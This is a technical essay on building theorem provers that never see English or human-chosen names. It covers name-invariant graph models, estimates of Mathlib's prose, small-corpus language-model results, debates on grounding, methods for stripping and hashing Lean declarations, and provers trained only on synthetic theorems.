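Both versions are name-free, so the table measures what a prover gains from knowing that a symbol in one clause is the same as a symbol in another, not the effect of names. NIAGRA also beat TRAIL, an earlier system, by 14 percentage points when both were trained on one set of Mizar problems and tested on another. That comparison doesn't measure the effect of names either, because neither system uses them. The claim about spurious correlations is plausible, but testing it would require a version of NIAGRA that reads names, which Fokoue and colleagues don't report.

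### Dependent types in Agda

Statements in Lean, Coq and Agda are harder to turn into an unlabelled graph than first-order clauses are, because their types can introduce variables and refer to them later, and can also refer to any earlier definition or theorem. *Learning Structure-Aware Representations of Dependent Types* (Kogkalidis, Melkonian and Bernardy, 2024) addresses this for Agda, where people usually write proofs directly as programs.

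They object to encoders with a fixed list of known symbols. Such an encoder assigns the same meaning to every occurrence of a string, even when two authors use it differently. It also maps every name outside its list to a single "unknown" symbol, so the statements in a library from a new field may all look alike. Splitting names into subwords avoids the second problem, but renaming a variable still changes the encoding.

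Their model, QUILL, represents a reference by what it refers to. A variable refers to the place that introduced it, much as Lean's kernel uses numbers for bound variables. For a reference to an earlier theorem, the model builds a representation from that theorem's structure, so new definitions need no entry in a symbol list. A graph model for Coq by Blaauwbroek and colleagues, from the same year, also builds representations of definitions from their contents, but it has a table for a fixed set of symbols.

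The training data comes from finished Agda files. A program treats each part of each proof in turn as a missing piece, or hole, and records its type and the definitions available at that point. The model has to select the premises that help fill the hole. The records include names, but the model doesn't use them. Kogkalidis and colleagues report initial results in which QUILL beat strong baselines at premise selection. They also argue that the method would work for any language based on type theory, which would include Lean.

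### Approximate invariance for language models

A language model reads text, so making it name-invariant would mean changing how it receives its input. Olejniczak and colleagues propose dividing a prover's attempts among several equivalent versions of a theorem as a simpler approximation. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 50% on one version and 10% on another. Eight attempts find a proof 99.6% of the time on the easier version and 57% of the time on the harder one, an average of 78%. Four attempts at each version find a proof with probability 1 − 0.5⁴ × 0.9⁴, or about 96%, whichever version the user started with.

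In their tests, the method raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's success rate on a set of transformed inequalities from 37.3% to 45.5%, with 64 attempts per problem. It made little difference on ordinary benchmark problems, raising the success rate on the miniF2F test set from 66.8% to 67.6%. The automatic rewriting used Mathlib lemmas and simplification tactics, so these figures don't measure the effect of changing names.

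The same method could use random renamings. With enough of them, the success rate would hardly depend on the author's choice of names. But if a model does worse with every set of random names, dividing its attempts among them will not recover the loss. The model would also keep everything it learned from names and other English during pretraining, so a prover meant to lack that knowledge would still need an invariant design.

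### Why the gap with language models is hard to interpret

Name-free models have done worse than language models on hard problems. Olejniczak and colleagues write that graph-based methods capture symmetries such as variable renaming but "have struggled to scale to harder problems". They are describing earlier work and didn't test a graph model themselves. The three graph-based systems they cite date from 2020 to 2024, and the leading provers of 2026 are language models.

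The two kinds of system differ in many ways besides their use of names, so this gap doesn't measure the value of names. The network from 2019 used vectors of at most 64 numbers and five rounds of message passing, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B has about seven billion parameters. A language model has also trained on a huge amount of text, including mathematical explanations and often solutions to similar problems. The graph networks learned only from formal problems and proofs. The tasks also differ. ENIGMA's models score clauses for a prover that does the rest of the work, whereas a language model may have to write an entire proof. A language model would keep most of these advantages even if someone replaced every name in its prompt.

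A fair test would train separate copies of the same graph network, changing only the vectors that symbol nodes start with.

| Starting vector of a symbol | What the network can use |
|---|---|
| The same for every symbol of its kind | Structure within the problem |
| A random vector for each name, the same in every problem | Also what it learned about that symbol in other problems |
| A vector computed from the spelling of the name | Also the wording |

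As with Passport, the aim is to separate the benefit of identifying a symbol from the benefit of the wording of its name. The middle row shows what a model gains from recognising addition as the same symbol it saw in earlier problems, which a name-invariant model can't do. If the model in the middle row did much better than the one in the top row, and the one in the bottom row did only slightly better still, a designer could replace every name with a fixed random string and lose little performance.

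## Estimating what a system with no other English could learn

A language model trained from random weights on Mathlib's source files is the opposite of a name-free network. It receives every name, docstring and comment in the library, but no other English. What it could learn from them depends first on how many words they contain.

### How many words the library contains

A rough estimate multiplies three numbers,

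*W* = *L* × *p* × *w*,

where *L* is the number of lines, *p* is the share of lines that are prose, and *w* is the average number of words on a line of prose. Asher and Pellegrino counted 2.36 million lines. No measured value of *p* seems to exist, so the other two numbers are guesses. The middle column below is the central estimate, 1.9 to 4.7 million words.

| Share of lines that are prose | 5 words a line | 8 words a line | 12 words a line |
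|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 million | 1.9 million | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 2.9 million | 4.7 million | 7.1 million |

The central estimate works out to between 7 and 19 words for each of the library's 254,173 declarations. That is plausible for a library where many theorems have no docstring, most definitions have a sentence or two, and every file has an introduction. A proper count would not take long. The program that Asher and Pellegrino wrote to measure proofs already separates comments from code, so someone could count the words in the comments it discards.

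These words include each file's opening comment, which adds almost nothing because its text, about 20 words, is nearly identical in every file apart from the names and the year. Identifiers would add many more words to the total, but they draw on a small vocabulary (`add`, `mul`, `le`) and don't form sentences.

The estimate covers only Mathlib. If the four large AI-generated libraries have the same share of prose as Mathlib, adding them would raise the total to between 11 and 26 million words.

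### What language models learn from 10 million words

BabyLM is a yearly competition to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the 2026 rules. Entrants in the smallest track may use 10 million words of text, which is at least twice the central estimate for Mathlib. They may show the model at most 100 million words in total, counting repeats.

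Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, list ten of the highest-scoring public entries in this track as of 8 September 2026, including two of their own. The table gives the range of scores on five tests, all run without further training on the test's own questions.

| Test | What the model has to do | Scores | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair | 67.1 to 73.1 | 50 |
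| Entity Tracking | Work out where things are after several moves | 16.6 to 29.4 | About 20 |
| COMPS | Give a property to the right concept, or pass it on to a new member of a category | 52.1 to 55.4 | 50 |
| EWoK | Judge which statement fits a described situation | 49.8 to 56.1 | 50 |
| GlobalPIQA | Choose the sensible way to do an everyday physical task | 36.1 to 40.7 | 37.5 |

The guessing score for Entity Tracking assumes five possible answers per question, as in the 2025 version (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

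These models have learned a fair amount of grammar and very little about the world. The entry with the best overall score got 49.8 on EWoK, which is no better than chance. Charpentier and colleagues say that when they added tasks in 2025, they left out any that a model could not reasonably learn from the BabyLM text, so the tests are not unusually demanding.

Older experiments cover sizes on either side of the Mathlib estimate. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) tested models trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, along with one trained on about 30 billion. The models learned agreement ("the keys are", not "the keys is") almost entirely between 1 and 10 million words. They kept improving up to 100 million words on grammar that links distant parts of a sentence, as in questions with "which" or "who".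 On a test that requires common sense to decide what a pronoun refers to, scores rose significantly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words, although these results were noisy.

The same order appears within a single training run. *Probing Across Time* (2021) tracked the language model RoBERTa during training and found that it acquired knowledge of language first, and factual and commonsense knowledge later. The order was largely the same when the amount or kind of training text changed.

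A bigger model doesn't make up for missing text. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, trained models with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10 to 100 million words. Larger models always fitted their training text more closely, but beyond a certain size they often did worse on the tests, most clearly when trained on the least text. On COMPS, a partial exception, scores kept rising with model size, especially at 50 and 100 million words. Gülbahar and colleagues suggest that extra parameters help a model store associations between concepts and properties.

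A model would probably learn less everyday English from Mathlib than from a BabyLM corpus of the same size. More than a quarter of the standard 100-million-word BabyLM corpus is speech addressed to children, and most of the rest is children's stories, film subtitles, conversation and a simplified Wikipedia. These texts often mention people, food, rooms and objects, yet models trained on 10 million words of such material scored barely above chance on EWoK, though the ten entries did not all use this mixture because entrants may choose other text. Mathlib's docstrings are mostly present-tense statements about sets, functions and equations. A model could learn from them how "if", "every" and "is" work, but it would see few sentences about things falling, breaking or being eaten.

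Mathlib has one advantage over BabyLM's training text, which is that its docstrings appear directly above the formal text they describe. A model can therefore match "nonzero" with `a ≠ 0` thousands of times. No BabyLM test measures knowledge of mathematical English, but a prover trained on Mathlib might do well on such a test.

### Whether text alone can convey what words refer to

All these tests measure how a model handles sentences. A separate debate, mainly among linguists and philosophers, is whether a model that has received only text can learn what the words are about.

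Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. They define form as the observable marks or sounds of a language, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate with it. That intent usually concerns something outside language, so they conclude that a system with access only to form has one side of the relation and no way to learn the relation itself.

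Their main example is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus is very good at finding statistical patterns but has never seen anything on land. After listening for a while, it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It can keep up small talk by imitating replies it has heard. Then the islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't work out a useful answer.

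Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that reference is only one part of meaning. They argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Someone who knows that a debt is owed, can be repaid and may earn interest understands a good deal about debt, although there is no object to point to. Text contains many such relations, and a model can learn them.

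Another reply is that reference matters but doesn't require contact with the thing referred to. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen draw on a philosophical tradition in which a word refers through its history of use in a community. Someone who has only overheard the name "Tsirelson" can still use it to ask who Tsirelson was. A language model's words may refer in the same way, because the model learned them from people who used them to refer.

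A mathematical result in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) partly supports both sides. William Merrill and colleagues proved that a learner that can ask whether two expressions are equal in value can work out which expressions mean the same, if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. If values can depend on context, this may be impossible for any program.

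Bender and Koller's argument is weaker for the mathematical words in Mathlib. They accept that a system can learn meaning if its data also represents what the words are about. A prover that receives docstrings with formal definitions, and learns from the kernel which proofs are correct, has such data for "prime" and "commutative" but not for "laboratory".

### The quantum mechanics docstring on both views

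Mathlib's file on the CHSH inequality opens with the claim that the result "implies that quantum mechanics is not a local hidden variable theory". A system trained only on Mathlib would have seen this sentence, but no text from outside the library.

On Bender and Koller's view, the system is in the octopus's position. It can learn that the phrase "quantum mechanics" occurs near the name Tsirelson and the number 2√2. If someone asks which theory is not a local hidden variable theory, it may give the right answer. But it has no access to particles, detectors or experiments, and it is likely to misread the words around the phrase. In most of Mathlib, "local" describes certain rings or properties that hold near a point, "variable" is a Lean command or a symbol in a polynomial, and a "theory" in the files on logic is a set of sentences. A system that combined these senses would read the docstring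 as a remark about algebra or logic.

On Piantadosi and Hill's view, the system could understand a little more. Part of what physicists know about quantum mechanics is mathematical, and the file contains some of that. It connects one limit with quantities that all commute and a higher limit with quantities that don't. But if understanding a concept consists of connecting it to other concepts, a phrase with very few connections gives very little understanding. The file doesn't link quantum mechanics to atoms, light, heat or measurement, because these words rarely occur there with their physical meaning.

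If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the system's words could refer to quantum mechanics from the start. This would not change what the system can do, since a speaker can refer to something while knowing nothing else about it.

The three positions disagree about whether the system understands the phrase, but a designer could conclude from any of them that one such docstring, with no other English to connect it to, would not let the system predict an experiment or build a device. The disagreement would matter more for a system trained on a whole physics library, where the connections are much denser.

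### Associations, stated facts and hints of a world

A system trained only on Mathlib might learn three things from its English: associations among words, facts the text states outright, and hints that people and a physical world exist. The experiments on small corpora support only the associations with any confidence.

A model trained on a few million words should learn which words go together, which endings agree and which phrases tend to follow a given name. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested improved quickly at this between 1 and 10 million words of training text. A prover can use such patterns without knowing anything about the world outside the library, as Passport did with shared spelling.

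**Stated facts.** Mathlib's maintenance code includes a statement that Windows forbids certain file names, such as `CON`. A large model could certainly memorise that statement, but it is much less clear that it could use the fact elsewhere, for example to explain why a program failed on one computer and worked on another. The low scores on EWoK and COMPS suggest that it could not. This evidence is indirect because those tests mostly cover knowledge that a corpus implies in many places, rather than single facts stated once or twice.

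A fairly small experiment could settle this. Researchers would train two small models from scratch on copies of Mathlib that differ in one sentence, with `CON` in one copy and `DOG` in the other, and repeat this for a few hundred such facts. They would then have each model complete the original sentence and several rewordings of it. If a model gave its own copy's answer in the rewordings as well as the original, it would have learned something closer to a fact, rather than just memorised a string.

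The library contains evidence that it had authors, such as surnames, dates, first-person remarks and error messages "aimed at humans". To use this evidence, a system would have to treat the text as the product of some process and reason about what kind of process it was. None of the BabyLM tests measures anything like that. The closest evidence comes from a prize-winning paper at the 2025 workshop, which Charpentier and colleagues report tested whether models notice when a speaker breaks the usual conversational rules of being relevant and informative. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

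Small language models are a poor guide to this last kind of gain, however. BabyLM models reason poorly as well as knowing few facts. Charpentier and colleagues found that models of this size can't reliably pick up a task from examples in a prompt, and cite earlier work in which the necessary mechanism appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A prover could pass that point without seeing any more English by practising on program-generated theorems. It might then reason far better than any BabyLM model despite having read the same few million words. Nobody has tested what such a system would infer from a list of authors. Even if it concluded that beings called "humans" read its error messages, it would know almost nothing else about them, whereas Kumar and Garrabrant worry about a detailed model of people.

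### When the model has already read general text

None of this applies to a prover that began as an ordinary language model. The largest model in the study by Zhang and colleagues, though small by current standards, had trained on about 30 billion words, 6,000 to 16,000 times the central estimate for Mathlib. Such a model's training data already includes a great deal about physics and people, so the CHSH docstring adds hardly anything. Mathlib's word count therefore can't be used to estimate what a pretrained prover doesn't know.

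A designer who wants no other English in the system also has to check its smaller parts. A tokenizer built from web text contains a list of common English words, roughly in order of frequency. English can also enter through a premise selector's pretrained encoder, or through training examples that another language model wrote. The BabyLM organisers have faced the same problem. They let entrants train on text from an outside model if its words count towards the word limit, but they forbid copying that model's tokenizer, weights or output probabilities.

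## Removing the words and checking what is left

To train a new prover on Mathlib without its English, a designer has to delete the prose and replace the names. The prose is simple to delete because the kernel never receives it. Replacing the names takes more care, since notation, tactics and programs that generate theorems depend on them, and one inconsistent replacement can break many proofs.

### Stripping the source files

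The procedure starts with a table ρ that gives every name in the library a unique replacement. Mathlib has about 420,000 theorems and definitions. There are about 1.2 million strings consisting of a letter followed by three letters or digits, so most new names can be shorter than the old ones. The program that picks the new names should skip strings that are words, such as `mean` and `case`. The rest of the procedure has six steps.

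1. Delete all docstrings and comments, including the licence and authors at the top of each file, and switch off the linters that require them.
2. Write out shorthand and notation, so that every reference to a declaration uses its full name.
3. Apply ρ to declarations, structure fields and modules, and replace the names of bound variables and hypotheses with `v1`, `v2` and so on.
4. Replace strings that only people read, such as error messages and deprecation messages.
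5. Replace the names of tactics and Lean's own keywords.
6. Rebuild the library and compare every statement with the original.

Software already exists for much of steps 2 and 3. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a free online service with 14 tools for editing and checking Lean files. Its `normalize` tool expands abbreviated names, unfolds notation and removes namespace blocks. Its `rename` tool changes a declaration's name and every reference to it, including shorthand like `h.symm`. Both tools edit one file at a time, so stripping Mathlib would require an extra program to apply the same ρ to all the files.

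Renaming a folder from `NumberTheory` to `m17` removes a word but keeps the files grouped, and grouping helped Passport's provers. To remove the grouping too, a designer can put all the files in one folder and drop shared prefixes from names, except where Lean requires them, as it does for a type's constructors.

Some strings have to stay because they are part of the mathematics. A theorem about the length of `"abc"` may become false if a program changes the string. Text can also get into a term without anyone writing it there. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that Lean's `panic!` command writes the position of the source line into an error message that becomes part of the elaborated term.

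Step 5 is awkward to carry out inside Lean because some tactics refer to particular lemmas by name in their code. It is easier to leave the real library untouched and put a translation program between Lean and the model. The program applies ρ to everything the model receives, including Lean's error messages, and reverses ρ on everything the model writes. Keywords and tactics such as `theorem` and `simp` go into the same table. Consistent renaming doesn't change which proofs the kernel accepts, so the model gets the same verdicts as it would from a rebuilt library. Rebuilding the stripped version once is still a good test of the table.

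### Programs that build names

Some of Mathlib's names do not appear in its source files because a program generates them. Li and colleagues found the tag `to_additive` on 13,664 declarations (5.8%) and the tag `simps` on 6,830 (2.9%).

The `to_additive` tag normally names the additive copy of a theorem by translating words, so that `mul_left_comm` becomes `add_left_comm`. Here is the tagged theorem before and after stripping, without its types and proof:

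```lean
@[to_additive]
theorem mul_left_comm : a * (b * c) = b * (a * c)

@[to_additive r2k8]
theorem h0vq : o3ja v1 (o3ja v2 v3) = o3ja v2 (o3ja v1 v3)
```

The name `h0vq` contains no word to translate, so without the explicit name `r2k8`, the copy would get the same name as the original and Lean would report an error. The tag can still translate the statement, because it looks up the additive partner of each constant in a table that earlier tags filled in.

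The `simps` tag generates theorems about the fields of a newly defined object and names them after the object and the field. Other files cite these names, so ρ has to include them. The safest way to get a complete list is to read it from the built library rather than the source text.

### Checking the rebuilt library

A library can still compile after a theorem has lost its proof or changed its meaning. Lean accepts a file containing `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, with only a warning. AXLE's `verify_proof` tool compares each theorem with a separately supplied statement and rejects mismatches, `sorry`, and any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. The tool assumes that every declaration entered Lean in the normal way. Comparator is stricter and rechecks the declarations from scratch. It took about 99 times as long at the median in tests by Xin and colleagues, but that matters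 little for a check that a designer runs once.

The comparison should use elaborated terms, because deleting a line can change the meaning of text elsewhere. Che and colleagues describe a Mathlib commit that changed `open Classical in` to `open scoped Classical in` above a definition. The text of the definition stayed the same, but its elaborated body changed, which also changed the terms behind 26 theorems. To check a stripped library, a program would apply ρ to each original elaborated statement and test whether the result equals the new one.

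Finally, a program should list every identifier and string left in the text the model will receive. Each one should be in the table's new column or on a short list of known exceptions.

### Exporting kernel terms

Another option is to skip the source files and export the terms that the kernel checks. The program in *A simple declaration exporter for Lean 4* writes out the contents of chosen modules and everything they depend on. The result has no docstrings, comments, notation or tactics, but it does have names. Three lines in its older format show how they are stored:

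```
1 #NS 0 Prod
0 #EV 0
1 #EJ 1 1 0
```

The first line records `Prod`, the type of pairs, as name number 1. The next records the innermost bound variable as expression number 0. The last takes the second component of that variable, which is a pair, using only the numbers. Each piece of a name is written out once, so a program can remove the words by replacing the strings on the name lines. Lean has already resolved any shorthand, so the program doesn't have to interpret it.

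Some of these names contain prose. According to a December 2025 thread on the Lean community's forum, the exporter could not handle the current Mathlib because Mathlib's library notes, which are passages of documentation, had produced declaration names with spaces in them. A program that searched only comments for English would miss these names.

### Storing terms by hash

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string, and in practice different data never produce the same string. In a content-addressed library, each declaration's identifier is the hash of its contents. If a declaration *d* mentions the constants *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ, its identifier is

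*h*(*d*) = *H*(shape of *d*, *h*(*c*₁), …, *h*(*c*ₖ)),

where the shape is the term with all its names removed. Renaming `double` to `xq7` changes neither its own hash nor the hash of any theorem about it.

*yatima*, a compiler project for Lean, uses hashes that don't depend on the names of definitions or local variables. The newer *Ix* stores the names in a separate object, and its decompiler merges them with the rest of the code back into a Lean program. *Ix* is meant to produce very short certificates that a proof is correct, but a designer could also use this separation to withhold the names from a model and restore them afterwards. According to its documentation, *Ix* is pre-alpha and should not be used for any purpose. Its compiler and decompiler tests need 128 GB of memory.

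Removing names completely can merge definitions that people want to keep separate. In *Content-hashing declarations*, a forum discussion between Commelin and Carneiro (2025), Mario Carneiro gives the example of two types, `Meters` and `Feet`, that each contain a single real number. Without names they have the same hash, so a function defined on `Meters` would also accept `Feet`. Johan Commelin replied that this wouldn't allow anyone to prove a contradiction. Carneiro preferred to give every definition its own node, distinguished by something like a serial number, and to attach names on top. A model trained on such a library without the names would learn that the two types are separate and have the same form, but not that they are units of length, because only the English conveyed that.

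### What each option costs

| | Stripped source | Renamed kernel export | Hashed terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability for people | Poor, though layout and proof steps remain | Very poor without a separate printer | Very poor until someone restores the names |
| What the prover writes | Tactics | Complete proof terms | Complete proof terms |
| Search by words | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Pretrained language models | Can use the format, but lose familiar names | Have probably seen little text like it | Have probably seen little text like it |
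| Getting human names back | Reverse the table | Reverse the table | Merge in the stored names |

Search gets worse under all three. The retrieval system in *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?*, for example, compares search terms with the beginnings of declaration names and returns the matching signatures and docstrings. On a stripped library, it would find nothing useful and have no docstrings to return. Methods that match whole symbols, such as MePo, would work as before.

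Losing familiar names is a disadvantage only for pretrained models, which already know English, so removing the words makes most sense for a model that starts from random weights.

Reversing the table restores only the names of existing theorems. If the prover introduces a lemma or definition of its own, a person or another program has to work out what it means and name it.

### Recognising a declaration by its structure

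The mathematics left after stripping is often enough to identify a declaration. ProofPatch, a tool for recording that someone has reviewed a Lean statement, uses this to follow renamed theorems when it determines whether a review still applies after the library changes. It stores a fingerprint of each elaborated statement that leaves out the theorem's own name and the names of bound variables. If a theorem disappears and exactly one new theorem has the same fingerprint, ProofPatch treats it as the old one renamed. In 229 pairs of consecutive Mathlib revisions, it followed seven renames.

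ProofPatch would not work unchanged on a fully stripped library, because its fingerprints include the names of the other constants in a statement. Hashes like *h*(*d*) do not include those names, so anyone with a copy of Mathlib could compute them for both versions and pair the declarations whose hashes agree. This would reconstruct most of ρ.

The pairing is ambiguous only where two declarations have the same structure, and a recent search for duplicate theorems suggests how common that is. Leßmann, Henniger and colleagues (2026), in *Hashing Theorems Modulo Rewrites and Binder Permutation Enables Equivalence Search*, compared 286,224 statements from Mathlib and two smaller Lean libraries. Their program ignores the names of bound variables and the order of hypotheses, and it applies a few simple rewriting rules. It would match these two statements about natural numbers:

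- For all *m* and *n*, if 0 < *n* and *m* divides *n*, then *m* ≤ *n*.
- For all *n* and *m*, if *n* = *m* · *k* for some *k*, and 0 < *n*, then *m* ≤ *n*.

The program unfolds "divides" in the first statement to get the equation *n* = *m* · *k*. It then turns both statements into graphs with the same parts: three numbers, an equation, the condition 0 < *n* and the conclusion *m* ≤ *n*. For every match, it builds a proof that the two statements are equivalent, and Lean's kernel checks that proof.

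It found 7,525 groups of equivalent statements with 15,834 members, so about 94% of the statements had no equivalent. One pair, `Submodule.FG.exists_rTensor_fg_inclusion_eq` and `TensorProduct.eq_of_fg_of_subtype_eq`, are in different files and have different proofs. Their structure shows that they state the same fact, but their names give little hint of it.

The 94% is only a rough guide to a stripped library, because Leßmann and colleagues left the names of constants such as `Nat` in place. Removing those names would create many more twins. `Mul` and `Add`, for instance, both describe a type with one operation on two arguments, and Mathlib has thousands of pairs of theorems linked by `to_additive`. But someone matching the libraries could still narrow each such theorem to two candidates, and could often tell which is right from how other declarations use it. In the definition of a ring,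 multiplication distributes over addition and not the other way round.

This kind of matching needs a copy of the original. A model trained from scratch on the stripped text doesn't have one, unless someone later gives it access to the internet or an unstripped library. A pretrained model may have memorised much of Mathlib. It can also recognise theories it has seen elsewhere, as a graph network did when it guessed most of the missing symbol names in Mizar problems.

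### A nameless definition of probability

Mathlib defines a probability measure as a measure whose total mass is 1. After stripping, the definition might read:

```lean
class b7qk {v1 : Type} [w3ze v1] (v2 : n5ta v1) : Prop where
  d2hy : v2 j8mc = x4rs
```

This says only that `v2`, applied to one thing, gives another. To go further, a reader has to look up the other names. In simplified form, their definitions say the following:

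- `w3ze v1` is a family of subsets of `v1`. It includes the empty set, the complement of each of its members, and the union of any sequence of its members.
- `n5ta v1` is a function that gives each set in the family a value from 0 to infinity. The empty set gets 0, and the union of a sequence of non-overlapping sets gets the sum of their values.
- `j8mc` is the set of all elements of `v1`.
- `x4rs` is the number 1.

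Words such as "sequence" and "sum" would also be random strings in the library, with definitions further down. A patient reader with mathematical training could still work through those definitions. The rules for `w3ze` are those of a sigma-algebra, which mathematicians use mainly to define measures, and the rules for `n5ta` are those of a measure. Length, area and mass also follow the rules of a measure, but the requirement that the total is 1 suggests probability.

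Later declarations would confirm the guess. One would define two sets as related when the value of their overlap equals the product of their values, which is the definition of independent events. Another would have the form of the law of large numbers.

The reader has now identified the theory, but they connected it with chance using what they already knew. The definition applies just as well to shares of a hectare of land.

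### A test of what remains recognisable

A designer can measure how much remains recognisable by asking a strong model to name the stripped declarations. The test should use definitions, because most theorem names only repeat the words in their statements.

Suppose the designer draws 400 definitions at random from different parts of the library. For each definition, the model receives the stripped text, the definitions it depends on and a few theorems that use it, and must choose the original name from a list of 20. The 19 wrong names should belong to definitions from the same subject with the same number and kinds of arguments, or the model could rule them out without understanding the definition.

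Guessing would give 20 correct answers on average, and seldom more than about 29. If the model gets 180 right, its success rate is 45%, with a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 50%. Some of those answers would be lucky guesses. If the model recognises a share *r* of the definitions and guesses the rest, then 0.45 = *r* + 0.05(1 − *r*), so *r* is about 42%.

The designer should also ask for names without offering a list, since no one would supply a list in practice. Chance is harder to define then, but one way to estimate it is to shuffle the correct names among the 400 definitions and score the same answers again. This second score shows how often the model would be right just by giving common names.

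Two further conditions would help explain the result. In one, the model receives the same identifiers and strings in random order, which destroys the structure. If it still beats chance, the stripping has probably left some English behind, and the designer can look for it in the definitions the model named correctly. The other uses definitions added to Mathlib after the model's training ended. A much lower score on these would suggest that the model recognised the older ones from memory.

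A high score shows that a system that already knows mathematics can recognise the content, but not that a prover trained only on the stripped library would know what the content is about. A low score is also limited evidence, because another model might do better, and a program that matches hashes against the original would identify most of the library without a language model.

### Training without a human library

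A designer can avoid the problem of stripping words from a human library by not using one. The prover then needs another source of theorems to practise on, and the obvious one is the axioms.

In *Learning To Prove From Synthetic Theorems*, Aygün, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) generated theorems by starting from the axioms of a subject such as geometry, drawing ten random inferences in a row, and taking the last result as the theorem to prove. They made 25,000 training theorems for each of ten sets of axioms. A basic prover then tried to prove them, and a neural network learned from the successful proofs which clauses tend to be useful. They tried two kinds of network, and neither used names. One used only counts, such as the number of distinct variables, and the other used a graph.

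The researchers tested the provers on 606 problems written by people, from the TPTP collection.

| Prover | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Basic prover, without learning | 255 |
| Graph network, trained on synthetic theorems | 296 |
| Network using counts, trained on synthetic theorems | 326 |
| E, default settings | 329 |
| E, automatic settings | 529 |

Training on random theorems helped with human ones, although E's hand-made search rules did far better. Of the 351 problems that the basic prover couldn't solve, the network using counts solved 77 after training on random theorems and 45 after training on human ones. The human training set was much smaller because it included only proofs that the basic prover had found, so these results don't show that random theorems are better training data.

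Aygün and colleagues suggested training the program that proposes theorems together with the prover. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, present a system called Minimo that does this. It consists of one small language model that starts from random weights and repeats a cycle:

1. The model writes 200 conjectures. At each point, a program works out which symbols could continue a meaningful statement and lets the model choose only among those, so even an untrained model writes well-formed conjectures.
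2. The model searches for a proof of each conjecture.
3. A program collects training examples from the searches, including the failed ones. A search that fails to prove 2 + 1 = 0, for instance, may prove 2 + 1 = 3 along the way.
4. The model trains on these examples. It also learns how difficult each proof was, so that it can aim for conjectures that are hard but provable.

The extra examples from failed searches were essential. The model could prove only 10 to 20% of its conjectures in the first round, and without those examples it ended up proposing only easy ones.

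Poesia and colleagues ran the cycle five times for each of three subjects: propositional logic, arithmetic and groups. For groups, the average proof of a conjecture grew from 2.67 steps to 5. The model also got better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and the Natural Number Game, which it had never trained on. Only the final version of the model proved that succ(*n*) + *m* = succ(*n* + *m*), which requires induction on the right variable.

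Minimo's training text contains hardly any English. The axioms use names such as `nat` and `and`, and the prompts include the labels "STATE", "POLICY" and "VALUE". The model reads text one character at a time and has no pretraining, so replacing these words with random strings would probably not hurt its performance.

The system also can't save a theorem and use it in later proofs, so every proof starts again from the axioms, and proofs soon become too long to find. Its conjectures became harder mainly by becoming longer. The one with the longest proof in the groups experiment was that if *e* = (*g*⁻¹)², then *e*² = *e*(*e*(*e*((*g*⁻¹)²))), where *e* is the identity element. A mathematician would not find this interesting. Poesia and colleagues also note that a large library would slow the search too much unless the system learned to select premises.

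Synthetic training has worked much better in the narrower field of geometry. AlphaGeometry trained on hundreds of millions of problems generated from the axioms of geometry, and Poesia and colleagues describe it as highly effective on olympiad geometry problems. It relied on a solver built specifically for geometry, whereas Minimo's method works with any set of axioms.

The largest recent proofs in Lean have come from a different kind of AI system. Leßmann and colleagues mention Anthropic's 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's account of the project includes excerpts from the reasoning of Claude, a general language model trained on a great deal of human text. Minimo's model has 8.45 million parameters, about 1/800 as many as DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, and the runs behind its main results took 288 GPU hours. This comparison doesn't show how far training from axioms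 would get with similar resources.

Poesia and colleagues hope that later versions will invent definitions and build their own library. Such a library would have no human names to remove, and people would have to work out what its definitions mean before using its theorems.
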